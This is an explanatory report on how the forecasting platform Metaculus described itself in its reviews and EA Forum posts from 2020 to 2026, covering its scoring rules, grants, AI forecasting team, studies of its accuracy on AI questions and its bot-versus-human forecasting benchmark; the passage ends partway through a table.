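# Metaculus's annual reviews and platform updates on the EA Forum, and how they treated AI

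## What Metaculus is and how it reports on itself

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform based in Santa Cruz, California. Users assign probabilities to future events, and the platform combines these probabilities into a single forecast for each question and scores each user once the outcome is clear. Questions cover subjects such as flu seasons, elections and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

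Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015, according to the *Metaculus* page on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a public discussion site for people interested in finding the most effective ways to do good. Metaculus's own FAQ lists only Aguirre, a physicist, and Laughlin, an astrophysicist, as founders. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the benefits and safety of technologies such as AI, so at least one founder was already thinking about AI when he came to forecasting. Gaia Dempsey was CEO in 2022. Deger Turan became CEO in 2024 after serving as president of the AI Objectives Institute, according to his Federation of American Scientists profile, *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

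Metaculus asks its users to estimate the probability of an outcome. It rewards accuracy with scores and medals, and in tournaments with cash. It resembles a prediction market but isn't one, because in a prediction market people buy and sell shares in an outcome, with real or play money, and the price serves as the forecast.

### How a question works

Any logged-in user can propose a question, although staff write many of them. Volunteer moderators, elected by the community, review proposals and usually decide within a week or two. Most of the work is in writing the resolution criteria, which define in advance what will count as Yes. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. One of its examples of a question that does poorly on this test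 is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The answer would be useful, but nobody has settled how to define such a goal or tell it from another kind. The usual remedy is to replace the big question with several narrow ones. AI is one of the site's primary focus areas, so its question writers often face this problem.

Each question has an opening date, a closing date, and an expected resolution date. On a binary (Yes or No) question, users move a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus tells newcomers that they will get the best score by entering the probability they actually believe. Users can revise or withdraw a forecast at any time until the question closes.

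The Community Prediction is the median of users' current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It moves when many people change their forecasts, but one extreme forecast barely affects it. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. By default it excludes forecasts by bots, which are programs that use an AI model to forecast without human help. Until November 2024 Metaculus also ran a more complex aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which used a statistical model to weight users. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better.)

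Metaculus illustrates the process with an imaginary question that stays open for five days and has three forecasters:

| Day | Alex | Bailey | Cedar | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80% | 60% | – | 70% |
| Day 2 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Day 3 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Day 4 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% |
| Day 5 | 80% | – | 20% | 50% |

On the first day only Alex and Bailey have forecasts, and the median is halfway between them. Cedar arrives on day 2 with a low number, which makes Bailey's 60% the middle value. Bailey withdraws at the end of day 3, and the median of the two remaining forecasts is 50%. The earlier values stay in the record. (The example uses plain medians; on a live question the newer forecasts would weigh more.)

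Suppose the question then resolves Yes. Metaculus gives each forecaster a peer score, which compares them with everyone else who had an active forecast on the same day. On day 1 the gap between Alex and Bailey is 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about 29 points. The question is open for five days, so one day counts for a fifth of that, and Alex gains about 6 points while Bailey loses about 6. After all five days, Alex has +96, Bailey +10 and Cedar −106. These totals add up to zero because any points one forecaster gains here are lost by the others.

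Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. For example, they resolved "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" as No because the rate fell below 5% before the deadline. They resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and since April 2023 they have been able to annul a question when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count towards anyone's score.

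Metaculus also pays Pro Forecasters, or Pros, to work on some projects. It recruits them mainly from users with the best track records, though people who have done well elsewhere can qualify. It looks for a history of clearly explained reasoning as well as accuracy, and partners who commission this work get written rationales along with the forecasts. The team formed in 2022, when, according to Dempsey, the company recruited more than 30 people in response to the war in Ukraine. The Pros now also forecast a subset of the questions in each season of the company's AI benchmark. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) presents their results, together with those of the wider community, as the standard for the bots to beat.

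### The posts

Most of what Metaculus publishes about itself is short. Staff post news on the company's site under the labels Programs, Research and Platform, then share much of it on the EA Forum as linkposts. These link to a text elsewhere and often include a summary or the full text. On 22 April 2026 the Forum's Metaculus tag held about 130 posts, nearly 60 of them by a staff member who signs as christian. Typical titles are "Metaculus Launches Q4 Quarterly Cup!" and "Metaculus Introduces Multiple Choice Questions". Many of the other posts are analyses by forum users. Staff sometimes give small features only a few lines, as when christian used *christian's Shortform* to tell readers about a button for reaffirming old forecasts.

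The same text can appear in several places. Gaia Dempsey, posting under her first name, published the company's letter about 2022, *Metaculus Year in Review* (Gaia, 2023), on Metaculus's own site on 5 January 2023. A day later, christian posted the full text on the EA Forum as a linkpost to Dempsey's copy on the blogging platform Medium. Dempsey's *Metaculus Year in Review* is also on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI.

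That letter is one of only two posts in these lists that review a whole period of the company's work. The other, "The State of Metaculus" (Metaculus, 2025), covers mid-2024 to early February 2025. No review of 2023, 2025 or 2026 appears among the Forum's tagged posts up to April 2026, in Metaculus's *News* for February to October 2025, or in its list of AI benchmark posts, which runs to May 2026. A review of 2026 would hardly be due yet if it came out in January, as the first did. The other gaps are odder, because when Metaculus became a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to stated public benefits as well as profit), it told users that its team would report on those commitments every year (Metaculus, 2022).

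Such reports may exist elsewhere. If Metaculus published a review of 2023 only on its own site in January 2024, and nobody shared it on the Forum, none of these lists would include it. The closest substitutes are narrow. A "Community Giving Report" from October 2025 covers 2023 to August 2025 but is about donations, and Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* brings together 11 analyses from a single program.

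That program, the AI Forecasting Benchmark, is a series of tournaments that compare bots with one another and with Pros. Most of the long posts since 2024 are about it. In October 2025, Metaculus reported on the second quarter of that year. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covered the spring 2026 season, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covered the summer. The earlier posts most relevant to AI are job notices, including one from July 2022 for someone to lead Metaculus's work on AI forecasting.

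| Date | Post | Author | Type and place | AI in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Jul 2022 | Metaculus is seeking experienced leaders, researchers & operators | christian, for Metaculus | Job notice, EA Forum | Seeks an AI Forecasting Lead |
| 12 Sep 2022 | Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation | Metaculus | Company news, own site | Advertises three AI forecasting jobs |
| 18 Oct 2022 | Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting | christian | Job notice, EA Forum | A whole team to forecast AI |
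| 6 Jan 2023 | Metaculus Year in Review: 2022 | Dempsey, via christian | Review, EA Forum | The new AI team; a report on AI and nuclear command |
| 19 Jun 2024 | Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series | christian | Tournament launch, EA Forum | $120,000 in prizes for a contest between bots |
| 10 Oct 2024 | Can AI Outpredict Humans? | Tom Liptay | Results, EA Forum | First results of bots against people |
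| 5 Feb 2025 | The State of Metaculus | christian, for Metaculus | Review, EA Forum | The bot tournaments; an index of readiness for AGI |
| 28 Oct 2025 | Q2 AI Benchmark Results | Benjamin Wilson, for Metaculus | Results, EA Forum | Pros well ahead of bots |
| 12 Feb 2026 | Introducing FutureEval | Deger Turan | Program news, own site | New name and home for the benchmark |
| 16 May 2026 | AI Forecasting in 2026: What 11 Analyses Say | Ben Wilson, for Metaculus | Synthesis, own site | Where bots stand against several human groups |
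| 2 Sep 2026 | Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone | Wilson | Results, own site | Pros narrowly ahead |
| 1 Dec 2026 | FutureEval Summer 2026 Results | Wilson | Results, LessWrong | Pros ahead by a margin that chance could explain |

The posts in the table treat AI only as something for people to forecast until January 2023, and from June 2024 they also treat it as a forecaster. In May 2022, two years before Metaculus announced its AI forecasting contest, the forum user MathiasKB posted "Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions", an experiment with an early language model from OpenAI. The table overstates AI's share of all the posts, since most of its rows were included because they involve AI. Only about one in five of christian's titles mentions AI or a bot, and the rest cover topics such as respiratory disease, climate tipping points, scoring rules and events.

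### Who responded

On 22 April 2026, Dempsey's letter reviewing 2022 had 25 points and 2 comments on the EA Forum, and the 2025 post, "The State of Metaculus", had 17 points and 1 comment. Only one of the three comments came from an outside reader, who asked under Dempsey's letter for a quicker way to create private questions and for an explanation of a chart. The other comment there is a reply from someone who offered to pass the idea to "our Product team", and the comment under the 2025 post is a summary generated automatically by the Forum's software.

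This is normal for the company's announcements. The median post by christian had 13 points, and about seven in ten had no comments, so both reviews did slightly better than usual. Forum readers gave far more points to analysis. Charles Dillon's 2021 study of accuracy across time horizons had 127, and a 2023 comparison of Metaculus with the prediction market Manifold, by a user called nikos, had 111. The highest-scoring of christian's announcements, on the plan to open-source the site's code, had 75.

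The 2025 review drew many more comments on Metaculus's own site. It had 38 in a copy of the site's *News* page whose newest entries date from 17 October 2025. Even there, the posts that draw comments are mostly those that affect active users. A June 2025 notice about the automatic withdrawal of old forecasts drew 70 comments, while that month's long report on bots and Pros drew 3.

None of these figures measures readership, so the number of people who read the 2025 review on the EA Forum is unknown. Points are votes for minus votes against, and the Forum gives established members' votes more weight, so 25 points does not mean 25 people. Neither points nor comments count people who read a post without voting or commenting, and a linkpost sends some readers to the source, where they may comment instead. Comment counts also vary slightly, with two of Metaculus's own lists showing 11 and 9 for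 the same benchmark report. That variation is too small to explain a gap of 38 comments to 1, which is decent evidence that discussion of the 2025 review took place among Metaculus's own users.

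## The review of 2022 and the money behind it

### Hiring, 2020 to 2022

Metaculus advertised for its first product manager on 17 November 2020. According to *Metaculus is hiring a product manager!* (fianxu, 2020), the company had begun that year to offer forecasts directly to organizations, which had brought in new funding and leadership. The manager would work on data products for decision-makers, a system of small payments to supplement the site's points, and diagrams of how one event changes the odds of another. AI came up only in the last item on the list, "machine learning optimizations". The company claimed "more accurate results than any other known forecasting system" on its own site, but only "a great track record" in the version it posted on the EA Forum.

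Not long before, Metaculus had no full-time staff. In March 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Aguirre $70,000 of the $150,000 he had asked for. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, wrote in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) report that he expected the platform to struggle without at least one person fully dedicated to it. He also mentioned that the team was helping set up a private copy of the site for questions about AI. The fund's *April 2020* (2020) report lists a second grant of $65,000. By then, as far as Habryka knew, Tamay Besiroglu was working on Metaculus full time. Habryka had also come to prefer Metaculus in some ways to the Good Judgment Project, a rival with more money and people. He liked Metaculus's questions better, and its users could enter a whole probability distribution.

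Metaculus first advertised a job with AI in its title in July 2022, two months after Open Philanthropy awarded it $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Metaculus is seeking experienced leaders, researchers & operators for high-impact roles* (christian, 2022) listed an AI Forecasting Lead alongside a chief of staff, a chief technology officer (CTO), a program director and an analyst to manage projects for government partners. Dan Schwarz became CTO partly through that post, and by November he was recruiting engineers himself. In *Metaculus has new software roles* (dschwarz, 2022), he wrote that the company was "well funded by Open Philanthropy" and offered equity as well as competitive salaries.

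### The public benefit charter

In September 2022 Metaculus announced that it had become a public benefit corporation. Dempsey, who wrote the post, explained that most of the company's work was with nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academics, and that the new structure fitted this better. The charter has three commitments:

- to foster the growth and learning of the forecasting community and of forecasting researchers;
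- to support people and organizations that serve the public good by informing their decisions;
- to increase public access to forecasts of public interest.

The promised yearly reports were to cover these commitments, all of which are too loose to pass Metaculus's own clairvoyant test. The charter sets no minimum number of users, partners or published forecasts that the company had to reach to avoid failure.

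The post also names four main areas of focus: biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI. Of these, Dempsey discussed only AI in detail. She called its development and effects "some of the most astonishing and significant events of our lifetimes", with enormous risks as well as opportunities. She said Metaculus would build a team that forecast only AI, to help people through the arrival of transformative AI. The term usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

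This is a good argument that AI matters but a weaker one for the team, because Dempsey offered no evidence that forecasters can predict AI well, and most studies of Metaculus's accuracy on AI came later.

### The AI forecasting team

Metaculus appointed its senior machine learning engineer, Lawrence Phillips, as AI Forecasting Lead, and he began hiring for three more positions. Dempsey said he would soon publish a detailed roadmap. On 18 October, *Metaculus is building a team dedicated to AI forecasting* (christian, 2022) advertised the three jobs to EA Forum readers, opening with Dempsey's line about astonishing events.

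According to the full job adverts, the machine learning engineer would write software to extract information from research papers and blogs and turn it into a structured history of AI progress. The engineer would then build a model to forecast AI's capabilities, costs and alignment, meaning how far AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The quantitative analyst would work on an interactive public model of the path to transformative AI and on causal models to help people choose between alignment strategies. A third researcher would write reports, some of them public. Metaculus expected others to be confidential and to feed directly into decisions at "influential organizations". Confidential reports fit the charter's commitment to informing decisions but don't increase public access.

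All three jobs involved forecasts about AI. Machine learning would help with the research, but nobody on the team was assigned to test whether an AI could forecast as well as a person.

The team soon lost its leader. In August 2023, less than a year after Dempsey announced the promotion, Phillips and Schwarz founded the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Schwarz. FutureSearch later contributed to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The company lists a former research scientist and a former director of engineering from Metaculus among its vice-presidents. It's unclear whether Phillips published the roadmap, or how much of the planned history and models the team finished.

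### The proposal for a yearly AGI test

In August 2022 Metaculus asked readers what they thought of another AI project, an annual event to test the most generally capable AI systems available. Metaculus proposed to change the tasks every year and keep them from developers until the event, because developers can train a system for any test they know in advance, and a high score is then weak evidence of how general the system is. The event would measure what the AI researcher François Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle tasks that neither a system nor its developers have seen.

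The event would also help forecasters. A question about when AGI will arrive may stay open for decades, so the people answering it get almost no feedback, but a yearly test could supply questions that resolve within 12 months. For this reason, Metaculus wanted a numerical score that could distinguish between even weakly general systems, instead of a verdict on whether each one was general.

One reader worried that the event could do harm, because people are good at making numbers go up and a well-publicized score would push developers to improve their systems faster. At least three people at or associated with Rethink Priorities, a research organization, shared this view, though none with much confidence. A Metaculus representative called the concern valid and said the company shouldn't go ahead before thinking through the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, and consulting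 several disinterested parties.

The event doesn't seem to have taken place. The closest thing to it is the 2024 AI Forecasting Benchmark, which guards against training for the test in a different way. Metaculus pointed out when it announced the series that the outcomes of forecasting questions are not yet known, so it's hard to train a model narrowly to game them. But the benchmark tests only forecasting, while the 2022 plan was to measure generality across many kinds of task.

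The reader's objection also applies to the newer benchmark. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, considered a version of this objection when it invited bids for AI forecasting tools. Its *Request for Proposals* acknowledges that such projects might speed up AI by producing training data or encouraging developers to pursue higher benchmark scores. The funder judged the net effect more likely to be good, partly because the sums were small.

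### Dempsey's review of 2022

Dempsey's letter, published in January 2023, has 19 bullet points under five headings. Most of the forecasting work in it concerns the war in Ukraine or infectious disease.

Metaculus opened a tournament on the war 48 hours after Russia invaded Ukraine. It then worked with Peter Scoblic, an expert on nuclear security, on Red Lines in Ukraine, a project to estimate the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons. Metaculus's Pro Forecasters wrote up their judgments in a report on nuclear risk. The company also set up a review process for information that could do harm if published. Dempsey credited the community with "accurately predicting the war in Ukraine", but she gave neither the probability nor the date of the forecast, so readers can't check the claim from the letter.

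The work on disease has better support because outside researchers took part in it and helped write it up. Metaculus and the University of Virginia's Biocomplexity Institute ran a tournament to help COVID modelers. With the Virginia Department of Health, they also wrote a paper on combining human forecasts of the first Omicron wave with computational models. When clusters of mpox appeared in several countries in May 2022, users began forecasting its spread while data were still sparse. Tom McAndrew of Lehigh University worked with Metaculus on a paper about that effort, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Metaculus also ran a $25,000 biosecurity tournament with the Institute for Progress and Guarding Against Pandemics.

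That tournament accounted for almost a third of the year's prize money. Metaculus launched 13 tournaments in 2022 with $77,500 in prizes, an average of about $6,000 each. Dempsey singled out two others, the Sagan Tournament, which was about space, and Forecasting Our World in Data, named after a website of statistics on long-run global trends. The second asked for forecasts up to 100 years ahead on subjects such as life expectancy, carbon dioxide emissions and investment in AI. Forecasts that far ahead can't be scored in time to award prizes, so Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy at one and three years and for good analysis at ten years and beyond.

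When Metaculus launched that project in October 2022, it thanked the Future Fund for the grant that made it possible. The Future Fund's money came from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt the next month. A reader asked under the launch post whether Metaculus still had the prize money. Dempsey's letter calls the project "a standout launch" without naming its funder.

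The letter reports more than a million predictions on over 7,000 questions. Aguirre's grant application in early 2019 listed just over 120,000 predictions on about 1,000 questions, so the number of predictions had grown about eightfold in less than four years. To celebrate, Metaculus held a data science hackathon and a week of talks. It also placed forecasts in more than 800 articles on Improve the News, a project led by the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre. The *Metaculus Journal* published 40 essays, each with forecasts attached. When Metaculus advertised for writers, it offered $300 an essay plus $25 a question, and required at least two questions per essay. At those rates, 40 essays would cost at least $14,000.

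Engineers rewrote nearly the whole application. They added question groups for related questions and fan graphs, which chart forecasts for a series of them. They gave partners private forecasting spaces and an interface that could be translated into any language. They also changed tournament scoring. Dempsey wrote that headcount had doubled, though she didn't give the original number and some of the new engineers had yet to start.

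AI appears in three of the 19 bullets. One lists AI forecasting among four new teams, and another mentions investment in AI as a topic in Forecasting Our World in Data. The third describes the only finished work in the letter that centered on AI, a project with the Institute for Security and Technology on the nuclear relationship between the United States and China. The project focused especially on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and it led to a report that combined the views of outside experts with those of Pro Forecasters.

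By the same kind of count, disease comes up in five bullets, nuclear risk in four and climate change in one. The bullet on new tournaments mentions all four subjects, and without it AI comes up in two and climate change in none. In September, Dempsey had written about AI and set the other three areas aside. The difference is probably due to timing. She was recruiting for the AI team in September, and by January the team had little to report, while the war and mpox had created an immediate demand for forecasts. In the review, she didn't mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier.

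The letter is the closest thing to a first report on the charter. Dempsey noted that the company had committed itself to three public benefits, but she didn't list them or sort the year's work by them. Much of the work does fit those commitments. For example, the articles on Improve the News gave the public access to forecasts, and the hackathon served the community. The commitment to informing decisions has the least evidence, because Dempsey named many partners but no decision that any of them made differently.

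### The grants

The only outside funding the letter gives a figure for is the $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, Open Philanthropy listed five grants to Metaculus, totaling $11,882,400. *Metaculus — Platform Development*, from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), dates the largest to May 2022. The next two are from April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)*, and April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*.

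The $100,000 contract for an AI forecasting tournament must be the "July 2019 support" that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it explained the 2022 grant, since nothing else on the list is old enough. This fits *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), which dates Open Philanthropy's first commission to 2019.

The date of the remaining grant is less certain, but the first half of 2024 is most likely. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes a $532,400 grant for contests between language models and people, awarded through a call for tests of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* lists a $606,600 grant from the same call in March 2024, which went to the new company of Phillips and Schwarz, formerly of Metaculus. Metaculus announced its first contest for bots that June.

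| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | AI in the funder's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $70,000 | Expand the platform and its community | Private copy of the site for AI questions |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | AI forecasting tournament | The future of machine learning |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $65,000 | Make Metaculus useful to organizations | None |
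| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Platform and services | Extreme risks from AI |
| By October 2022 | Future Fund | Unknown | Forecasting Our World in Data | Unknown |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Platform | Better forecasts about AI |
| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | Platform | Better forecasts about AI |
| Probably early 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Forecasting tournaments | Language models compared with people |

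Dempsey wrote that the $5.5 million was core funding "to expand our work". Open Philanthropy said it made the grant because better forecasting tools would help it, the organizations it funds and many others plan in areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". The two accounts are compatible, since the grant was for the whole platform and not just AI. But Dempsey didn't mention in the letter that Metaculus's largest funder was interested in catastrophic risks, or that it expected to use the forecasts itself. For 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy again gave AI and biosecurity as its examples. It didn't mention Metaculus's other two focus areas, nuclear security and climate change, in any of its stated reasons.

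About 95% of Open Philanthropy's money went to the platform in general. The two grants specifically for AI total $632,400. The first, in 2019, was for people's forecasts about AI, and the second, about five years later, was for measuring how well AI systems could forecast.

Metaculus announced the 2022 grant on 28 July, well before the review, in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good* (Gaia, 2022). The platform grants of 2023 and 2024, worth $5.75 million together, fall between the periods that the company's two reviews cover, and the clearest public record of them is on the funders' own sites. The grants of 2019 and 2020 were too old to belong in the letter. Dempsey left out only one known grant for work done in 2022, the Future Fund's.

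No grant to Metaculus has turned up from Coefficient Giving under that name, which it adopted in November 2025. Its call for AI forecasting tools, which offered $8–10 million, closed in February 2026. For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, had to clear a higher bar than nonprofits. Anyone proposing a new test of forecasting accuracy had to make a strong case that it would improve on existing tests, and the funder gave Metaculus's benchmark as an example of an existing test.

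Later that month Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would finance fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026. Coefficient Giving still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, of which it names only Navigating Transformative AI. If Metaculus applies there, its work on AI will probably matter more than its forecasts of elections or epidemics.

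## Platform updates from 2023 to 2025

### How well Metaculus forecast AI

In 2021, Charles Dillon studied 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress to come faster than it did. In 2023, Metaculus and Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy each published another study.

*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (2023), by three members of Metaculus staff, was partly a reply to the forum user Vasco Grilo. His *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (2023) had found a worse Brier score on some AI questions than on the site as a whole, and Metaculus objected to the claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". The staff members scored all the resolved questions in Metaculus's AI categories, which were 64 binary questions with 10,497 forecasts and 88 continuous questions with 13,683. A continuous question asks for a number or a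 date, and each forecaster spreads probability over the possible answers.

Continuous questions were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecast of when something will happen implies a probability that it will happen before 2030, another that it will happen before 2031, and so on. The CRPS is the average of the Brier scores for all these implied forecasts, so the two scores are roughly comparable. The baseline is a forecaster who knows nothing, and so answers 50% to every binary question and spreads probability evenly over every continuous one.

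| Forecast | Binary questions (Brier) | Continuous questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower is better on both scores. On continuous questions, the Community Prediction's error was 44% below the baseline. When the researchers resampled the questions, the Community Prediction scored as badly as the baseline less than 0.1% of the time.

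On binary questions, the error was only 17% below the baseline. The researchers argued that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, can get a poor Brier score when the questions are uncertain. For an event with probability *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 when *p* is 30%. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a reasonable defense of the site's calibration, but it doesn't show that forecasters knew much, because someone who says 50% every time is also perfectly calibrated if half the events happen.

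AI was also harder for Metaculus to forecast than most subjects. Grilo gave the Community Prediction's Brier score across all questions as 0.127. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are inherently harder, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The researchers also warned that their sample mixed questions about AI capabilities with questions about funding, laws and export bans, so a good overall record did not guarantee accuracy on any one of these topics. A reader asked for the data and code, citing the "obvious conflict of interest" in a company grading itself. One of the researchers directed the reader to Metaculus's data interface and offered to send the code, which he called a bit of a mess.

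Prieto studied the tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. He checked where each true value fell within the Metaculus Prediction's range when the question closed. If forecasters have no bias, true values should fall evenly across the range, and over the whole tournament they did. But forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though by an amount that chance could explain.

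This would fit a world in which AI improves quickly on tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto had doubts about that reading because some of the other measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions, for example, were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations. He added that nobody had thoroughly vetted his results and few questions tested forecasts about the period well after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

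Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance". About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly across the possible values. The log score rises with the probability a forecaster gave to the true value, and an even spread scores zero. The forecasts' average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. In an earlier, smaller tournament, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.766, but on only 11 continuous questions.

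A Metaculus researcher objected under Prieto's post that 70% is not as bad as it sounds. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats an even spread on only two-thirds of rolls, because the unlikely totals sometimes come up. Many of the AI questions had also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus and makes the comparison with the rest of the site unfair. Both objections are sound. Still, the two studies agree on the main conclusions that the forecasts contained real information about AI and were less accurate than Metaculus's forecasts on other subjects.

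Metaculus kept adding AI questions. In December 2023 it opened a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One question in the second round was whether a frontier Chinese model would appear before 2027. In March 2024 Metaculus opened the Future of AI series, with questions from a list by the consultancy Arb Research. Their subjects included AI companies' safety teams and the EU AI Act. A series on technical benchmarks opened the same month.

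### New scores, open code and a new chief executive

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked users mainly by points, which built up with every good forecast and so favored people who forecast a lot. It then introduced two accuracy rankings. One averages a user's peer scores, so someone who researches a few questions deeply can reach the top. The other still rewards volume because it adds up a user's baseline scores, which compare each forecast with chance.

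Users could also win medals for writing questions and comments. To rank commenters, Metaculus used the h-index, a measure of scientists' influence. A user with an h-index of 10 has written at least 10 comments with at least 10 upvotes each, so one very popular comment isn't enough for a high rank. Metaculus awarded medals retroactively, back to the site's founding.

Turan took over from Dempsey as CEO a few months later. Dempsey had posted the 2020 job notice as fianxu. Before becoming CEO, she had been an adviser and the main force behind a pandemic project, according to Metaculus's announcement. Turan's background was in AI and public consultation. For his Stanford thesis, he used early language-processing tools to study about two million public comments on net neutrality. At the AI Objectives Institute, he developed Talk to the City, which the Federation of American Scientists describes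 as a platform to improve communication between under-resourced communities and the officials who serve them.

In a mid-2024 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*, Turan said that forecasting research had concentrated on accuracy and paid too little attention to whether anyone could use the results. He gave the example of a funder with $50 million to spend on reducing microplastics or the risks from AI. The funder needs to know what each option would change, and a very accurate forecast of something else doesn't help. He planned a series of "Minitaculuses", small versions of the site each devoted to one goal, such as reducing homelessness in San Francisco.

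In June 2024, Turan announced that Metaculus would release its code, which would allow others to run their own versions. When he joined, staff were already discussing the idea but worried about security and about users gaming the scores. He was reassured because the new scoring system had since run without problems. Metaculus kept the option of selling proprietary products to companies.

Readers disagreed about how useful the code would be. One reader from QURI, a research group that publishes its own forecasting software, expected the codebase to be too large and tangled for others to reuse as a whole. Another knew of several organizations that wanted an internal forecasting system and had found nothing good to build on.

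After rewriting its whole site, Metaculus released the code in October 2024. The new site had better profiles and notifications and let users zoom in on part of a forecast's history. According to Metaculus, by February 2025 a third of code contributors were from outside the company and a dozen organizations had copied the code. Code is easy to copy, though, and Metaculus reported only inquiries about running independent versions.

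### The plan of October 2024

Two weeks after the release, Sylvain Chevalier of Metaculus published *Predictions as Public Works Project* (2024), with input from Turan and their colleague Molly Hickman. He named three conditions that forecasts must meet before they can improve important decisions:

- They should be trustworthy, which means calibrated, accurate and hard to manipulate.
- They should be interpretable, because a newcomer doesn't know what to do with a forecast of 75%.
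- The questions should be relevant, so that a definite answer would change someone's mind.

The 2023 studies bear only on the first of these. Most of Chevalier's ideas were for the other two.

To make forecasts more relevant, he wanted to develop conditional questions, which Metaculus had offered since February 2023. In these, forecasters estimate how likely an outcome is if another event happens and if it doesn't. Because of confounding, the difference between the two forecasts may not show the event's effect. For example, forecasters might expect higher unemployment if a central bank cuts interest rates, but only because central banks often cut rates when they see a recession coming. A finance minister who compared the two forecasts could then wrongly conclude that the cut would raise unemployment.

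Chevalier suggested several ways around this. Metaculus could ask about many long-term consequences of a single yes-or-no decision, such as Britain's 2016 vote on leaving the EU. It could ask about policies that a government has credibly committed to. It could run contests to find the conditions that would shift a forecast most. It could also link several conditions into a tree, so that users could set one event to true and see how the other probabilities change.

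The boldest suggestion was to ask forecasters how much an action would change an outcome. Such questions can't be resolved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Chevalier accepted this and proposed giving more weight to people with good records on other questions. But skill at forecasting events may not carry over to judging causes, and Metaculus couldn't check whether it does without scores for the causal forecasts.

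To improve interpretability, he proposed a simpler view of the site for people who only read forecasts, and a structured way to record the evidence behind them. He described the existing solution as "please go and read 30 comments, 5000 words each." Language models would help by combining similar arguments from different users and suggesting reasonable starting points on questions with few forecasters. They could also turn a forecaster's written reasoning into a quantitative model, perhaps in Squiggle (a programming language for estimates), that other users could check for mistakes. In each case, AI would assist human forecasters rather than make the forecast itself.

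One reader found most of the post interesting but called its title and opening "more grandiose than necessary". Metaculus thanked the reader and removed the opening line but kept the title. The reader then withdrew the criticism and praised the team for writing up its plans.

### The State of Metaculus

*The State of Metaculus* (christian, 2025), the next broad account of the company's work, came four months later. It covered the period from mid-2024 and opened with record numbers of users. More than 17,000 people had registered for a forecasting contest with the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, over ten times as many as the year before. The contest had opened the previous day, so this figure doesn't show how many of them later made forecasts. Another contest, with Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had drawn over 3,000 forecasters, double the previous year's number.

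| Program | Prizes | Result or use so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecasting Benchmark, first quarter of 2025 | $30,000 | Just opened, with more types of question |
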